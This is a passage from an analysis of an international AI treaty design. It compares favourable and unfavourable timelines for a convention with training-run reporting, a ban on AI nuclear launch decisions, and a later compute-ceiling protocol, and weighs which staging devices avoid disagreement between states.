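Suppose governments combine the more realistic of these devices in one convention:

- Each party reports every training run on its territory above 10²⁵ FLOP. Governments apply this duty provisionally from adoption.
- No party lets an AI system decide to use nuclear weapons.
- The parties must adopt a protocol with a ceiling on training compute within two years of adopting the convention. Talks start at once, without waiting for the first COP.
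- The convention enters into force after ten ratifications. The protocol needs the United States, China and three others.

The favourable timeline assumes that talks on the convention take 18 months, as they did for the climate convention, and that the convention enters into force a year after adoption, about as fast as the Paris Agreement did. It also assumes that negotiators meet the deadline for the protocol, which then takes effect as quickly as the Montreal Protocol did.

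The unfavourable timeline assumes three years of talks, as for the Pandemic Agreement. It also assumes that governments refuse to apply anything provisionally and that the convention takes 2.6 years to enter into force, which is about the minimum now possible for the Council of Europe's AI convention. The protocol then takes as long as the Kyoto Protocol did from start to finish.

| Event | Favourable: years from the start of talks | Unfavourable: years from the start of talks |
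|---|---|---|
| States adopt the convention | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Reporting duty applies | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| Nuclear prohibition binds | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| States adopt the compute protocol | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Protocol enters into force | 4.8 | 15.8 |
| First ceiling applies | 5.3 | 18.7 |

On the favourable timeline, the ceiling takes effect about as soon as it would under a successful single treaty, and by then governments have been receiving reports on training runs for almost four years. On the unfavourable timeline, the convention imposes two specific duties after 5.6 years, but the ceiling comes far too late. The protocol could also fail altogether.

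Even on the favourable timeline, the ceiling starts 1.8 years after the protocol is adopted. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, it would fall about 25-fold before the ceiling started, so negotiators would have to agree on a formula for the ceiling or let an expert body update it.

The early duties would restrict very little. The reporting duty would not stop any training run. The nuclear prohibition would be a binding limit, but the leading countries would give up almost nothing by accepting it.

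### Does this bring back the disagreement?

Making the first treaty bind may simply revive the dispute that staging was meant to postpone. The tax talks support this objection. Because the protocols are already under discussion, governments are arguing about opt-outs and existing treaties now instead of in ten years.

The devices differ, however, in what governments have to agree on at the start. Provisional reporting avoids disagreement best, because a government that doubts the dangers of AI and one that fears them can both want to know what their rivals are training, though companies will still object to disclosing secrets. A low threshold for the convention also avoids disagreement, since no country is bound without its consent. Duties on which states already agree avoid it by definition, but they cover only the subjects of that agreement.

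Countries accept a deadline easily because missing it usually has no consequences. Adopting protocols with the convention exposes the disagreement early, unless the protocols cover easy subjects, as they did at Barcelona. Reserving benefits for parties starts a second argument, about trade. A freeze and a requirement that the leading AI countries join do the least to avoid the disagreement, because the United States and China would have to accept a restriction, or at least not block it, before negotiations on the permanent one had finished.

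The most promising combination may be a deadline with an automatic freeze if governments miss it. Governments would not have to accept a ceiling when they joined, and those that expected the protocol to be ready in time might think the freeze would never apply. On the unfavourable timeline above, the freeze would begin when the convention entered into force, 13 years before the protocol's ceiling. But the parties would still have to agree on a baseline, and a government that already planned to block the protocol would recognise the clause's effect and refuse it. The clause would therefore mainly influence governments that are undecided about limits, and could do little about a leading AI power that has already decided against them.
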